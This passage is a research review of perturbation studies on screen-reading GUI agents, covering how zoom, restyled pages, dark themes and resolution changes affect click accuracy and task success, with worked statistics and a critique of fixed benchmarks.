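# Perturbation studies of GUI agents under changed layouts, themes and screen resolutions

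## How screen-reading agents work and how a perturbation study tests them

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, meaning its windows, menus and buttons, by clicking, typing and scrolling. Current agents run on multimodal models, which take images as well as text as input. A user gives an instruction such as "add a purple background to this slide", and the agent works through the program step by step until it reports that it has finished. The agent needs no special connection to the software, so in principle it can use any program that a person can. But it depends on what the program looks like, which varies a great deal. People have little trouble moving between a spreadsheet on a laptop with a dark theme and the same spreadsheet on an office monitor with enlarged text.

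In a perturbation study, researchers change the appearance of software without changing its functions, then measure how much worse an agent performs on a set of tasks. These studies help show whether a benchmark score will hold on a real user's machine, since most benchmarks present each task in a single theme at a single resolution.

### One step, from screenshot to click

To carry out a request in a shopping app, such as "check the delivery status of my first order", a control program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request and a record of earlier steps. The model replies in text, usually a sentence or two of reasoning followed by a command such as click(840, 612), where the numbers are the horizontal and vertical positions in pixels. The control program performs the click, the app responds, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in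 *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, write this loop as a_t = π(q, h_t), where the agent π picks the action a_t at step t from the instruction q and the history h_t, which contains every screenshot and action so far.

That command contains two decisions. Planning is deciding which step to take next, here pressing the "Track package" button. Grounding is finding that step's target on the screen, here the point (840, 612). An agent can plan correctly but click forty pixels too low, on "Cancel order", or it can choose the wrong element and click it accurately. Park and colleagues found a planning error when they tested agents on recordings of real phone use. Asked about the delivery of a first order, an agent chose the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button, wrongly treating the name as the way to reach the delivery details.

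In practice, errors in reading the screen and errors in planning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If a low-contrast theme makes a button hard to see, the agent may conclude that the page has no such button and search the menus instead. The log then records a poor plan, although the agent's first error was misreading the image. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of error if they record only whether the task succeeded.

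Some agents read the accessibility tree, a text list of the controls on the screen with their names and roles ("button", "checkbox"), which operating systems and browsers maintain mainly for screen-reading software used by blind people. Such an agent can choose "button: Track package" by name and look up its position, which removes most of the grounding problem. A pixel-only agent sees only screenshots and acts through coordinates. In Set-of-Marks, a method between these two, software draws numbered boxes over the controls in the screenshot and the model answers with a number. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site lists Set-of-Marks among the methods explored for its benchmark of 369 computer tasks in a virtual machine.

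Park and colleagues describe a shift from agents that read structured representations of the interface to agents that read the rendered screen. One reason is that much software has an incomplete or badly labelled interface tree, or none. The shift makes appearance more important. For example, a dark theme changes nearly every pixel of a screenshot but leaves the text of the tree unchanged. A narrower window can affect both kinds of agent, because many programs move their buttons into a menu when space runs short.

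### Which changes count as changes of appearance

An appearance change alters how an interface looks or how its parts are arranged, but not its functions or the task. For example, the dock of application icons might move from the left edge of the desktop to the bottom, or a dark or high-contrast theme might replace the default colours.

The settings that affect size are easier to confuse with one another. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a button on a web page might be 100 pixels wide and 30 high. Setting the browser's zoom to 150% makes the button 150 by 45 pixels and rearranges the page around it, but leaves the browser's toolbar the same size. Setting the operating system's display scaling to 150% enlarges both the button and the toolbar, along with the menus and window borders of other programs. Lowering the screen's resolution to 1280 by 720 leaves the button at 100 by 30 pixels,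 but it now spans 7.8% of the screen's width instead of 5.2%, and less of the page fits. Shrinking the window also leaves the button the same size, but may move it as columns stack and toolbars collapse. Many agents also resize the screenshot before the model reads it, so the control program has to rescale the coordinates afterward.

Other disturbances also make agents fail, but they change more than the screen's appearance. A pop-up adds a step because the agent must dismiss it before continuing. A network error disables a function. Translation changes the words the agent must match to its instruction. Hostile content, such as web page text telling the agent to do something else, tests which instructions the agent will follow. If performance drops under any of these, the cause may have little to do with reading an unfamiliar screen.

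Personal content is a borderline case. Park and colleagues kept the structure of several mobile apps fixed and filled them with content matched to different users' interests. Across six agents, the share of subgoals achieved was 7.0 to 15.4 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens common to all users. But the subgoals differ between the two groups of screens, so part of that gap may reflect harder steps.

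### The paired comparison and its measures

The standard remedy for this problem is a paired design, in which the researcher runs the same agent on the same task, with the same starting files and step limit, and changes one thing. Tasks differ so much in difficulty that if an agent met one set in a light theme and a different set in a dark theme, differences between the sets could easily outweigh the effect of the colours. If the researcher switched theme and resolution together, there would be no way to tell which one affected the results.

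Hit rate and success rate are two common measures. Hit rate is the share of predicted clicks that fall inside the correct element's bounding box, the smallest rectangle around the control. Researchers usually compute it on still screenshots, with one instruction per image, so it measures grounding and leaves out most planning. Success rate is the share of whole tasks completed, which a program checks against the final state of the software, for instance by opening the saved file. It depends on both grounding and planning, and small losses in grounding can compound over a task. If a task needs 20 clicks and the agent can never recover from a miss, a hit rate of 98% limits the success rate to 67%, and a hit rate of 95% limits it to 36%. Agents often notice when a click did nothing and try again, so success rate depends less on hit rate than this calculation implies.

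A reported drop in success rate can also be ambiguous, because it may be absolute or relative. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks in the default theme and 30 of the same 100 in a dark one, its success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 25% of its original value.

A drop in score can give a different impression when reported in absolute rather than relative terms. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, interrupted OSWorld tasks with pop-ups, dialogs and shifts of focus. These interruptions change more than appearance, but the design is properly paired because it uses the same 300 tasks, first undisturbed and then with one interruption each. They tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open pixel-only agent model with 7 billion parameters, and counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The score fell from 22.7% to 20.3%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%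 in relative terms.

Nearly all of that loss came from 86 tasks chosen because the model sometimes solved them, where the score fell from 73.3% to 66.3%. On the other 214 tasks, it fell from 2.3% to 1.9%, or from five tasks solved to four. That is a drop of only 0.4 percentage points, but a relative drop of 20%. A low score can't fall by many points, so a small percentage-point drop from a low starting score is poor evidence of robustness.

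### Variation between runs on an unchanged screen

An agent's results also differ from run to run even when the interface stays the same. Models usually generate text partly at random, and programs and web pages respond at varying speeds. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the agent framework Agent S3 with OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so the outcome varied between runs for about 42% of them. A study that ran each task once in a light theme and once in a dark one would therefore see many successes turn into failures, and the theme would not be the cause of all of them.

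Removing the model's randomness does not eliminate variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B set to always choose the most probable next word, using a computation method that gives the same result however a server groups its requests. The model averaged 29.0% success over three runs but completed only 20.5% of the tasks in all three. The two figures would have matched if every run had been identical. The remaining variation presumably comes from the environment, for example a screenshot taken just before a page finishes loading.

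The same paper includes a small experiment on desktop appearance. It compares three runs on the default Ubuntu desktop with a set of one default run and two runs on altered desktops. The alterations were to the dock position, icon theme, cursor size, time zone and, on one desktop, the wallpaper.

| Agent | Mean success, default | Mean success, altered set | Solved in all three runs, default | Solved in all three runs, altered set |
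|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, including under McNemar's test, a standard check for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Kimi was so inconsistent on the default desktop that the alterations made no visible difference.

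These figures probably understate the effect, because one of the three runs in the altered set used the default desktop. If that run was typical of default runs, Claude's success rate on the altered desktops was about 66%, a fall of 4 percentage points instead of 2.7. The experiment also changes several things at once, including the time zone, which is not purely cosmetic because it can alter the dates and times that programs display. The results are therefore better evidence that cosmetic changes can slightly affect a strong agent than that any particular change does. The experiment's most useful feature is that it compares the altered desktops with repeated runs on the default one.

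### Blind replay on fixed benchmarks

Agents now score highly on OSWorld. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures for OSWorld-Verified, a repaired release of the original tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. The most recent OSWorld score is the 89.3% that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports for that model on OSWorld 2.1, but it isn't comparable with the earlier scores. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as a separate, harder benchmark of 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Anthropic's score for version 2.1 also includes partial credit and covers only an offline set of tasks.

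A high score on the original tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on changed screens, because each OSWorld task always starts from the same saved state of the virtual machine. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) showed how much this matters in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the recorded clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen.

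| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Success of that model | Success of blind replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The researchers left out 105 tasks from MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, because their own systems could not run them reliably or the tasks were faulty. In their own benchmark, DigiWorld, they vary the screens on purpose.

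A script that replays a model's recorded actions can outscore the model, because the script can be built from whichever attempt succeeded. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 50% and three attempts, that is 87.5%. One success is enough on a benchmark that always starts and responds in the same way, because the same actions will work again.

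D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether the correct sequence of actions is known. The experiment does not fully support this, because the recordings came from models that did read the screen, and the result does not show that Claude or Gemini had memorised the tasks. It better supports the conclusion that a score on a fixed benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has learned where the buttons are, because both would do well as long as the buttons stayed in place.

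DigiWorld consists of 15 Android apps, each with about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting states. Replay worked there only for simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place. The drop to 6.9% is not due to appearance alone, since the data and starting states changed too. A change of colour alone would not affect a script that doesn't read the screen, though it might affect an agent that reads pixels.

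To isolate the effect of appearance, D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of DigiWorld runs that differed only in theme, which covers colours, fonts and layout density. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate differed between themes by an average of 16 percentage points, ranging from 5 in one shopping app to 31 in a video app. Changing the data instead produced an average difference of 17 points. Both figures are averages of absolute differences, so gains and losses do not cancel, and chance variation between runs would keep the averages above zero even if the themes had no effect. The 16-point figure should therefore not be read as a drop in the success rate.

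D'Oro's talk on the work, in AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), draws a related distinction between variation in the agent's actions and variation in its surroundings. Repeated runs on one screen capture only variation in the agent's actions. In the team's simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on repeated runs alone contained the true score just 17% of the time. Allowing for differences between configurations raised that to 56%, and also allowing for differences between tasks raised it to about 95%. A perturbation study faces the same problem, because ten runs in one dark theme can measure that theme's effect quite precisely and still poorly predict the effect of another theme.

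## Browser zoom, restyled pages and smaller text in the GUI-Perturbed study

The themes in DigiWorld changed colours, fonts and spacing together, and the agents had to complete whole tasks, so a lower score could have come from any of those changes at any step. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, April 2026) tested single clicks instead. It measured grounding alone, by how often clicks hit their target on screenshots of web pages and then on altered versions of the same pages.

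### How the researchers altered the pages

The pages came from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks that includes an archive file of each page. Because an archive holds the page's code, the researchers could edit the page, open it in an automated browser and take a new screenshot. They used four versions of each page. The first was the original. The second had a new visual style, chosen at random from web design fashions such as "neobrutalism" and "glassmorphism", and its buttons were in a shuffled order. The third showed the page at 70% scale, to imitate a common browser zoom setting. The fourth reduced each font to 80% of its size, but never below 11 pixels, and left the layout largely unchanged.

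Reviewers then checked every step by hand. They kept a step only if, in all four versions, the page was realistic, the bounding box around the target was correct, and the instruction fitted no other element. This left 390 steps.

Each step has two instructions, which a program writes from templates. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to a landmark, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The landmark is the clickable element nearest to the target, and the program chooses it after altering the page. If shuffling the buttons puts a different element nearest to the target, the relational instruction changes along with the page. Direct instructions don't depend on a landmark, so they give a cleaner comparison between the original and altered pages.

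All three models have 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model for images and text. UI-TARS-1.5-7B builds on it with further training on interface data, which Wang and colleagues put at roughly 50 billion tokens. GTA1-7B builds on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewards clicks inside the target. Each model answered every instruction twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once without doing so. Every altered version therefore has 12 comparisons with the original (three models, two kinds of instruction, two reasoning modes), each with 390 matched pairs.

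### Hit rates on the altered pages

The table averages the two reasoning modes. Falls are in percentage points, and a negative fall is an improvement.

| Model | Instruction | Hit rate, original page | Fall at 70% zoom | Fall when restyled | Fall with smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | Direct | 92.8% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1-7B | Relational | 65.8% | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Direct | 91.0% | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
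| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Relational | 35.0% | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 86.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relational | 45.0% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Zoom lowered all six hit rates by 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Restyling caused a significant drop in 1 of 12, and smaller text caused none.

On direct instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 9.0% of targets on the original pages and 15.1% at 70% zoom. Because it missed few targets to begin with, this drop of about six points in its hit rate meant about two-thirds more errors. On relational instructions, its hit rate fell by fewer points but lost a larger share of its original value, 15% compared with 7% on direct instructions.

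The single significant result for restyling, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on direct instructions, is weak evidence because twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. But the study could also have missed small effects. If a tenth of the predictions change in a comparison of 390 pairs, accuracy would have to fall by roughly 3.5 points to count as significant.

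The smaller-text version was also mild. It shrinks 16-pixel text to 12.8 pixels, compared with 11.2 at 70% zoom, and shrinks 12-pixel text only to 11. Under the published formula, text that starts below 11 pixels gets larger. The result shows that these models tolerate slightly smaller text, but not how they would handle text as small as that on the zoomed pages.

### Flip rate and McNemar's test

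If an alteration turned 40 hits into misses and 40 misses into hits, the hit rate would stay the same even though the outcome had changed on 80 screens. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of matched pairs whose outcome changed in either direction. If b of n pairs went from hit to miss and c went from miss to hit, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the net fall in hit rate is (b − c)/n.

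| Altered version | Hit to miss (b) | Miss to hit (c) | Flip rate | Net fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 |
| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 |

These totals cover all 12 comparisons, or 4,680 pairs. Restyling changed nearly as many outcomes as zoom did, but most of its losses and gains cancelled out. At 70% zoom, losses outnumbered gains two to one.

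McNemar's test uses only the pairs that flipped to check whether such an imbalance could easily arise by chance. If an alteration has no systematic effect, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so b and c should be close. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where subtracting 1 corrects for treating whole counts as continuous. If there is no real effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 70% zoom, b is 169 and c is 79, which gives 89²/248, or about 31.9. GTA1-7B happens to have the same counts.

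That calculation overstates the evidence because it pools four comparisons that use the same 390 screens. If a button becomes hard to hit at 70% zoom, the model may well miss it under both kinds of instruction and in both reasoning modes, and the pooled test counts this as four separate losses. In the extreme case where the four results for each screen always agreed, the independent counts would be about 42 and 20, and the statistic would fall to about 7, which is still significant. Wang and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because they test each comparison separately. Zoom had a significant effect in all four comparisons for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, in three for GTA1-7B and in two for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

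Pooling the 12 restyling tests would make the effect look significant, because it counts each screen up to twelve times. The totals of 378 and 320 give a statistic of about 4.7, even though 11 of the 12 tests found no significant effect separately. Restyling may lower these models' scores by about a point, but 390 screens are too few to establish that.

### Flips without a change of appearance

Some predictions would have flipped even if the pages had not changed. Wang and colleagues publish their prompts and their rule for resizing screenshots, but not the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, so it is unclear whether decoding was deterministic. They also report no rerun on unchanged pages, which would have measured the background rate of flips.

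The paper first gives the zoom counts for UI-TARS-1.5-7B as 169 and 79, but they are 162 and 76 where it compares the model with its fine-tuned versions. The paper does not explain the difference, which a second run with some randomness could have produced.

The smaller-text version is a rough substitute for the missing rerun, because it was the mildest change and its flips include any that would have happened anyway. On direct instructions, smaller text flipped 4.2% to 7.8% of predictions, depending on the model, compared with 10.3% to 13.1% at 70% zoom, so zoom probably caused a good part of the flips on those instructions. On relational instructions, the ranges overlap slightly, at 14.1% to 16.7% for smaller text and 16.4% to 21.5% for zoom, so most of those flips might have happened anyway.

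On harder benchmarks, even a trivial alteration can flip many predictions. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to the screenshots of ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional desktop software with high-resolution screens and small targets. The border left the contents of each screenshot intact, yet 7.3% of GTA1-7B's predictions went from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. On average, the predicted click moved by 193 pixels. The total flip rate of about 15% was as high as the one for zoom in GUI-Perturbed, but accuracy barely changed. GTA1-7B hits only about half the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so it presumably has more borderline predictions there than on ordinary web pages. A high flip rate alone is therefore poor evidence that an alteration harms a model, and 70% zoom looks harmful because losses clearly outnumbered gains.

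### Direct and relational instructions

Changing the wording of the instruction affected hit rates far more than any change to the page. On the original pages, replacing a direct instruction with a relational one lowered the hit rate by 27.1 points for GTA1-7B, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 56.0 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. In one example, the model was told to click the link to the left of "Side effects". It correctly identified the link as "Interactions" in its written reasoning, then clicked a link on the right.

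Reasoning helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B somewhat, narrowing the gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points. With reasoning, GTA1-7B did worse on both kinds of instruction. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this decline came from reinforcement learning itself or from training the model to output only coordinates.

On relational instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B surprisingly scored 10 points lower than the general-purpose model it was built on. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate correct answers on interface data makes it better at matching names to elements but worse at spatial reasoning, and that reinforcement learning with click rewards restores its spatial reasoning. The results fit that account, but the training data and the training method both changed at each stage, so comparing the three models can't show which was responsible.

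Part of the drop may also come from unclear instructions. The program picks the landmark nearest to the target, but the target may not be the only button above that landmark, or even the closest one. The reviewers rejected ambiguous instructions, but their listed checks (matching text, matching element type and no duplicate targets) suit direct instructions better than relational ones. The study has no human score on relational instructions for comparison.

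Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, found this ambiguity when they built a similar test from screenshots of desktop software. Instructions that relied only on relative position, such as "icon between list and sidebar", often fitted more than one element. The team added visual details to those instructions and reviewed the results by hand, which left 1,712 instructions, or about 17 for each target. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed the target on 20.6% of them, compared with 65% of the relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the 1,712 instructions describe a target's looks as well as its position, which makes them easier. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the 56-point drop exaggerates the model's trouble with positional descriptions that a person would find clear.

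Larger models can have the same weakness. *GUI-Lens* (2026) reports that UI-TARS-72B-DPO is less than half as accurate on spatial instructions as on basic ones in UI-Vision, another desktop benchmark. With the GUI-Lens method, in which a general-purpose model crops the screenshot in stages before it clicks, accuracy drops by only 7.0 points.

### Whether the models memorised positions

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses at 70% zoom to memorised positions. They argue that the models learn where an element usually appears at a fixed scale, such as a search box near the top centre of the page, instead of how elements relate to one another. Zoom then moves the element away from its usual place. They report that models clicked on whatever now occupied the target's old position, but not how often.

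They also cite *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which varied the look of items on web pages while keeping the content the same, and measured how often agents clicked on or mentioned each item. That experiment shows which item an agent prefers when free to choose, so it is weak support for a claim about why models miss a target that the instruction specifies.

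The main difficulty is that zoom shrinks the target as well as moving it. At 70% zoom, a button of 100 by 30 pixels becomes 70 by 21, which is 49% of its original area. A click that lands 12 pixels above the centre hits the larger button but misses the smaller one, so a model with the same aim would miss more often even if it had memorised nothing. In an ordinary browser, a window at 70% zoom also shows about twice as much of a long page, which gives the model more elements to confuse with the target.

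Wang and colleagues show an error of this last kind in a blog post on the experiment. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was told to click the "View Deal" button for a particular flight. It found the button on the original page, but at 70% zoom it clicked a fake one in an advertisement. Memorised positions might explain the error, but so might the smaller text or the difficulty of telling two similar buttons apart.

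The location of the misses would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Clicks at 70% zoom should cluster around the target's old coordinates if models rely on memorised positions, or fall just outside the target if it is simply too small. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each click to the centre of the target and found no trend beyond what the hit rates showed, but they don't report the distance to the target's old position.

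The results for restyled pages count somewhat against the memory explanation. Shuffling the buttons changes their positions without systematically shrinking them, and it lowered scores by only about one point on average. If memorised positions were the main cause of the losses at 70% zoom, shuffling should have lowered scores more. However, the size of the moves is unknown, and shuffling may move buttons less than zooming does. A button that swaps places with its neighbour may move by less than 100 pixels, while a button 1,800 pixels from the left edge moves by 540 at 70% zoom if the page shrinks towards its top left corner.

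Zooming in would have been a better test, but the study did not include it. At 140% zoom, the targets would also move, but they would grow instead of shrinking. A model that relied on memorised positions should still do worse, while one that struggled only with small targets should do at least as well as before.

The closest existing evidence comes from cropping screenshots so that the model sees part of them at a larger scale. When Jandial and colleagues cropped screenshots to the target and its neighbours, 8 of the 12 models they tested missed more often. The miss rate for UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. This could support the memory explanation, since these models did worse even though the targets were larger, but cropping also removes context. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) attributes a similar loss to missing context on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark, where zooming in on every screenshot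 gave lower accuracy than using the full image.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are much smaller, enlargement seems to help. Zhang and colleagues had each model predict a click on the full screenshot and on several enlarged crops, then took the centre of the largest cluster of predictions. GTA1-7B's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 61.7%, though some of that gain may come from combining several predictions. In their border experiment, the predicted clicks moved furthest on high-resolution screens and for small targets. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* concludes from controlled experiments that models recognise the target well enough but can't keep a stable focus on it in cluttered, high-resolution images.

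Size and clutter therefore explain the losses at 70% zoom at least as well as memorised positions do. Memorisation may still contribute, but the GUI-Perturbed results don't show how much.

### Fine-tuning on altered pages

Wang and colleagues also tried to make UI-TARS-1.5-7B more robust by training it on altered pages. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They set the rank, which controls the size of these matrices, to 8, so training adjusted only 0.042% of the parameters. One training set contained restyled pages, another contained pages with zoom or smaller text, and a third contained all of these. Each had 6,500 examples. A larger set had about 25,000.

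None of the fine-tuning sets helped. The average hit rate on original pages fell from 63.3% to 63.1% with each of the small sets, and to 61.4% after three passes through the large one. At 70% zoom, the fine-tuned models lost 5.4 to 6.0 points, about the same as before fine-tuning. The large set also lowered accuracy by about 6 points on some desktop tasks in ScreenSpot-v2.

The altered pages may not be why training failed to improve the model, because 25,000 examples from ordinary datasets didn't improve it either. Wang and colleagues suspect the training recipe. They tested only one base model, one LoRA rank and one training objective (reproducing the text of the correct answer), and they don't claim that other kinds of training would fail.

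Reinforcement learning has worked better. In *VISTA*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen models on eight different crops of each screenshot and rewarded each click that landed inside the target. Every crop covered 90% of the screenshot's width and height, so the target's coordinates changed between crops and memorising a position was of little use. For models based on Qwen3.5, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than after the same kind of training on whole screenshots. Qiu and colleagues also report lower flip rates. These crops change a screenshot far less than 70% zoom does, so the benefit might not carry over. In a different setting, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentHijack* an adapted agent clicking accurately after the screen resolution changed.

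### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested three small, closely related models and no leading commercial agent. Jandial and colleagues tested a wider range, including OpenAI's Operator agent and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They shrank each screenshot and placed it over a desktop background, as if the program were running in a smaller window, a change that resembles zooming out.

| Model | Misses on full screenshot | Misses on shrunken window |
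|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 73.1% |

All 12 models missed more often on the shrunken window. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the smaller one in both conditions, but its miss rate still almost doubled. These losses are much larger than those in GUI-Perturbed, perhaps because the background adds distracting content and the instructions are harder. As with 70% zoom, the targets both move and shrink, so it is unclear which change causes the misses.

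Newer models are better at hitting small targets. A Qwen3.5 model trained by Qiu and colleagues reaches 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with about 50% for GTA1-7B. If small targets are the main problem, such models should lose less accuracy at 70% zoom, but their ScreenSpot-Pro scores aren't enough to confirm this.

The nearest test of more recent commercial models is *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which ran agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance. One of these shrinks the text on a web page to imitate small type or a zoomed-out display. It belongs to a group of visual disturbances that together lowered the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts by a relative 16.0%. The group also includes cookie banners and autoplaying videos that cover part of the page, so the 16.0% does not measure the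 effect of zoom alone.

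## Dark and black-and-white themes in the OpenApps study

A colour theme can change almost every pixel on a screen without moving or shrinking any buttons, so its effect is easier to isolate than that of zoom. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents identical tasks in light, dark and black-and-white themes. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed nearly every task in the dark theme. At a lower screen resolution, however, it did about as well in the dark theme as in the light one, so the colours alone can't explain the failure. The study comes mainly from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

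### Six configurable apps and fifteen short tasks

OpenApps is a set of six small, working web apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, an online shop and a code editor. Each app takes its colours, fonts and contents from plain configuration files, so a researcher can recolour a button by editing one line. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the apps' data, which makes it possible to change only the theme between runs.

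The default appearance is a light theme. The alternatives are a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a version with all text in Brush Script MT, a font that imitates handwriting. Four other versions change only the words. One is in German, and the others add long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete. The researchers applied each version to all six apps at once and did not combine a new appearance with new content in the main experiment.

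The fifteen tasks take only a few steps each, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or saving a town on the map. Scoring uses the apps' internal data rather than a screenshot, so a theme can't affect the scoring itself. The reward is 1 if the final state s_t equals the target state s_target and 0 otherwise, so an agent that adds "Buy milk" but also deletes another item scores 0.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the only agent in the main comparison that works from pixels alone. The other five models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Kimi-VL-A3B, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.6) also receive the accessibility tree, which colour changes do not affect, and can click an element by its number in that tree. All six models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best agents.

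### Success rates by theme

The table gives the average success rate over the fifteen tasks.

| Agent | Default | Dark | Black and white | Handwriting font | Reads the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% | Yes |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% | No |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% | Yes |
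| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% | Yes |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 36 percentage points in the dark theme, or 88% of its default score. Kimi-VL lost 9 points (43%) and Claude lost 6 points (8%), while GPT-4o gained 3. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA solved so few tasks in any theme that their scores are weak evidence about the effect of colour.

The number of runs behind these figures is small and somewhat unclear. Ullrich and colleagues mention three runs per task, each with a different random seed, but their percentages for single tasks imply that the number varied and was often higher. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B removed a saved place from the map in 93.33% of default runs, which requires at least 15 runs, while Claude forwarded a message in 20% of dark-theme runs, which could mean one success in five.

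Claude's 6-point drop could easily be due to chance. Given how much its results varied between runs of the same task, two sets of runs in the same theme would differ by at least 6 points roughly 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the number of runs. Kimi-VL's 9-point drop is more likely to be a real effect, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time with three runs per task and under 1% of the time with the larger numbers of runs. GPT-4o's gain is probably noise. It scored lower on the default version than on the other seven, including those with misleading and adversarial text, and there is no obvious reason why such text would help.

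Chance cannot plausibly explain UI-TARS-1.5-7B's drop in success under the dark theme. With three runs of each task, its successes would have fallen from about 18 out of 45 runs to about two. The drop also affected tasks that the model otherwise completed reliably. For example, it removed the saved place in all or nearly all runs in the default, black-and-white and handwriting versions, but never in the dark theme.

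The other two appearances did not visibly hurt this agent's performance, although both change the look of the apps considerably. In a smaller experiment, Ullrich and colleagues had it add items to the to-do list under three popular colour palettes, and it succeeded every time. It also succeeded every time with the fonts Inter and Open Sans, but only 33% of the time with Roboto. All three fonts are plain and legible, and 33% probably means one success in three runs, so this is weak evidence of a problem with Roboto. The palette results are more useful because they suggest that unfamiliar colours alone do not make the agent fail.

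The main experiment can't show whether the accessibility tree protected GPT-4o and Claude from the dark theme, because the models differ in much more than whether they read the tree. A separate experiment tested GPT-4o with the tree and with screenshots alone on navigation, to-do and calendar tasks. GPT-4o solved every task in both themes with the tree, and 11% in both with screenshots alone. The screenshot-only score was too low to show whether GPT-4o can read a dark screen.

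### The dark theme at three screen resolutions

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast may have caused the drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They also ran this agent at three screen resolutions in each appearance, and lower contrast does not fully explain the results.

| Screen resolution | Default | Dark | Black and white | Handwriting font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
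| 1280×720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
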